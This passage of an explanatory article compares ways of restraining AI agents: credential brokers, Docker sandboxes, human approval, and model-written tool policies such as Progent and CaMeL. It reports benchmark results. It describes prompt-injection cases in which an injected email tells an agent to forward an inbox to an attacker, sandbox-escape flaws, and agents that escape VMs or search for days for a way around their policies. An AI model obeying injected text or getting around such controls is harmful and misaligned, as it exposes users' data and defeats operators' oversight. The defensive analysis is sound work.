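A broker that holds a key for an agent still lets the agent do whatever the key allows, such as delete a database, unless the broker also checks the operation. Docker's chief operating officer runs brokers that connect an agent to Google Workspace and to Snowflake, a data platform, and can block particular operations. The agent can query a database through a broker without holding the database credential.

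The operator can also limit the credential itself to one task and have it expire soon afterwards. Against a fast agent, the narrow permissions probably matter more than the short lifetime, as they did with the node's temporary credentials at Hugging Face.

Short lifetimes are also inconvenient because credentials expire during long tasks, according to Docker's post. A broker can reduce this problem by renewing the credential, but the credential then lasts as long as the broker keeps renewing it.

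Brokers also have bugs. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws, includes two from October 2026. In one, two parts of the software treated the same host name differently, so login tokens that should have stayed on the host could reach the sandbox. This resembles CVE-2024-41110, where the plugin and the daemon received different versions of a request. In the other, code in the sandbox could add its own credential to a request, which might send the user's data to an attacker's account.

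### A private Docker engine

An operator can also leave the interface unrestricted and give the agent a separate copy of the thing it controls. Docker Sandboxes does this for the container engine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each agent gets a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and its own Docker engine. The agent has administrator rights there and can start containers with any settings. A container given access to the whole disk can reach only the virtual machine's disk, and deleting the sandbox also deletes the container.

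With a sandbox, nobody has to decide which Docker requests are dangerous, and the agent's requests are rarely refused. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* compares builds of the same website on a laptop and in a sandbox. The build took about 105 seconds on the laptop and 89 in the sandbox, a difference the paper attributes to normal variation. The test covered one project on one machine, but it suggests that sandboxes don't slow long builds much. They take time to start, though, which adds up for someone who creates dozens a minute, and they don't share downloaded images.

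The weak point is whatever the sandbox shares with the host, above all the project folder. Docker offers three arrangements:

- **Direct mount.** The agent edits the user's real files, and the changes appear on the host at once.
- **Clone mode.** The agent works on a private copy, and nothing comes back until the user fetches it.
- **No shared folder.** The agent works only on files inside the virtual machine.

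With a direct mount, the agent can change files that the user's own tools later run outside the sandbox, the same problem that Cohen and colleagues found in coding agents. Docker tells users to treat such files like a contribution from a stranger and review them first. Few people will do this thoroughly. After Claude Code reworked a site with 146 posts, the blogger checked that the site looked right and built correctly, but hadn't looked through every changed file and had never opened the folder where Git, a version control tool, keeps scripts that run automatically.

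Clone mode prevents this, at least until the user accepts the agent's changes. But the agent can still read everything in the original project folder, including password files that the user never added to version control. If it has internet access, it may be able to send those files to another machine.

An operator can also accidentally reconnect the agent to the host by adding a local MCP server. These servers run outside the virtual machine, and any containers they start use the host's Docker engine instead of the agent's private one. Docker says to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host.

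The software that maintains the boundary has also had flaws. stack.watch lists 12 in Docker Sandboxes in 2026, with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. The most severe, rated 9.4, could let code in a sandbox on macOS read and change files elsewhere on the host. Another could connect the sandbox to local sockets on the host, the kind of interface that a private engine is supposed to keep out of the sandbox's reach. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) records a third, which left a folder writable although the user had shared it as read-only.

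Twelve flaws in a year is a lot, though the product is new and people have been looking hard for them. An attacker has to find and exploit such a flaw, whereas an agent with the host's Docker socket can escape by sending Docker an ordinary request. A virtual machine may still not contain a model with strong hacking skills. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents escaped virtual machines through kernel flaws.

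### Asking a person

A wrapper can also hold a request until a person approves it. Chrome does this when an agent's server sends a request to debug the user's browser. When a settings file contains commands to run on the host, Docker Sandboxes shows the user the commands and runs them only after the user approves.

A person can judge things that are difficult to write down as rules, such as whether an email sounds like something the company would send, but human review is slow. Docker's chief operating officer calculated that a person spending 30 seconds on each of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would have needed 147 hours to review them all. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, and reviewing one decision per group would still have taken 52 hours.

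An ordinary coding session produces far fewer requests than an attack by a large number of agents, but the conclusion probably still holds, since users of Claude Code already approve nearly everything. Docker's post recommends letting routine, reversible actions through and giving destructive ones more scrutiny. In the test-runner example, the agent could start any of the twelve suites without asking, but a person would have to approve any change to the list. Such a change might come up once a month, which is rare enough for someone to read the request.

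### Policies that a model writes

In all of these designs, somebody has to decide what an agent may do. This is manageable for a test runner but not for a general assistant, whose needs change with every request. Miller likewise objects to sandboxes with a fixed list of permissions because the user often doesn't know in advance what a program will need, and its needs change as it runs. Researchers have therefore tried to generate the rules automatically for each task.

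*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for tool calls. Its policy is a set of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software checks each call against these rules and, by default, blocks any call that matches none of them. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what a certain email says. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The email is a to-do list with a task to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, a chat service. The model therefore proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack, and later restricts the Slack messages to one recipient. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule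 in the policy allows sending email.

The injected text could also fool the model that writes the policy. To guard against this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new policy with the old one. Progent applies the new policy automatically only if it allows no tool calls that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten scenarios and five kinds of attack. The agent and the policy writer both ran on GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it.

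However, the headline results don't show much about the solver. The researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when a reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed this reviewer had strong security awareness. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a real user would see few questions and might read them properly.

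Progent can't stop an attack that changes only what the agent tells the user, for example by making a summary misleading, because the agent makes no forbidden tool call. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts the agent more. It turns the user's request into a plan, written in a limited form of Python, before the agent reads anything untrusted. A malicious email can then supply data to the plan but can't add steps to it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also checks each tool call against the origin of its data. It might reject a payment to an address from a stranger's web page, for instance.

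These checks provide much of CaMeL's protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model while the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

### The cost in lost tasks

Other groups have measured this tradeoff. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. With Progent, 3.8% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 60.8% of the ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 29.9% of the tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) finds a similar pattern. On its own tests, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks and agents completed 69.2% of tasks. On a different set, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and agents completed 31.0% of tasks.

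Both papers present competing systems, so their researchers had a reason to prefer results that make the older systems look less useful. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt Progent and CaMeL to its test. An agent without a defence also fails some tasks, so these percentages overstate the loss caused by the defences. The gap between Progent and CaMeL in *SecureClaw* is more informative because both faced the same tasks.

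*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) does include agents without a defence. It measured how many of 112 tasks from a benchmark called AssetOpsBench each model completed with and without CaMeL:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
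| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

The paper reports that more capable models tend to lose less, but Claude Fable 5 doesn't fit this trend well. On a second benchmark the order reversed, with GPT-5.5 losing about 13 points and Claude Fable 5 about 7, not counting tasks that the model refused. Most of these figures have margins of error between 6 and 11 points, so the safest conclusion is that CaMeL still makes strong models fail some tasks they could otherwise do, and that how many depends heavily on the kind of work.

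Some designs appear to interfere less with an agent's work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while an earlier system, IsolateGPT, lost up to 34%. This comparison, too, was made by the developers of one of the systems. According to the survey of authorization architectures, the field has no agreed way to evaluate such tools. The survey recommends that researchers report wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks.

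These experiments also concentrate on prompt injection. They don't show how well a policy restrains agents that spend days searching for a way around it, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Why wrappers fail in use

One operation that is too general can undo the wrapper's restrictions. For example, a developer might add an "extra options" field to the test runner to help with a difficult bug. If the wrapper passes the field's contents to Docker, the agent can again choose the shared folders and privileges, even though the tool still has twelve suites and looks almost the same.

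An agent can also create a general operation itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, one task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. CaMeL is supposed to fix the plan in advance, so the agent wrote a plan that could carry out any instruction it found there, using any tool. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent.

A shell is the most common general operation. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL to agents that work through a shell, and ran 200 combinations of attack and task in each condition. Neither defence clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. Progent also cut task success by 64–75% on three of the four models for which *INFUSE* measured it. According to the paper, these results apply only to its own adaptations. But they make sense, because rules about tool names and arguments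 work well when each tool does one thing, and an agent with a shell does nearly everything through a single tool whose argument is a program.

This weakens the case for automatic policies, especially for coding agents, since most of them have a shell. A private instance or a sandbox around the shell seems a better basis for these agents, with narrow tools for the few jobs that need access to something outside.

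Wrappers also often fail because the agent can still reach the raw interface. A careful test runner would be pointless in a sandbox like the early ai-jail, which passed the Docker socket in by default. Similarly, Shi and colleagues explain that when operators install Progent as a proxy in front of an existing agent, it can't check the agent's built-in tools, because those calls never pass through the proxy. Building Progent into the agent's code covers these tools, but not every operator can change that code.

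Finally, people remove wrappers that get in their way, as when the tester deleted an address list to make the Kitesurf browser work. Docker's chief operating officer expects teams to loosen one control after another until the agent works again. An overly strict rule causes a visible failure the same day, but it may be years before an overly generous one causes any trouble.

Figures from ordinary computing suggest that people usually grant more permissions than are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

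People are less tempted to remove a wrapper when the operator makes small exceptions easy to get. If a developer with a difficult bug can get another test suite approved in ten minutes, they have less reason to ask for the Docker socket. The operator can also check the wrapper's log of refused requests to find legitimate jobs they forgot to allow.
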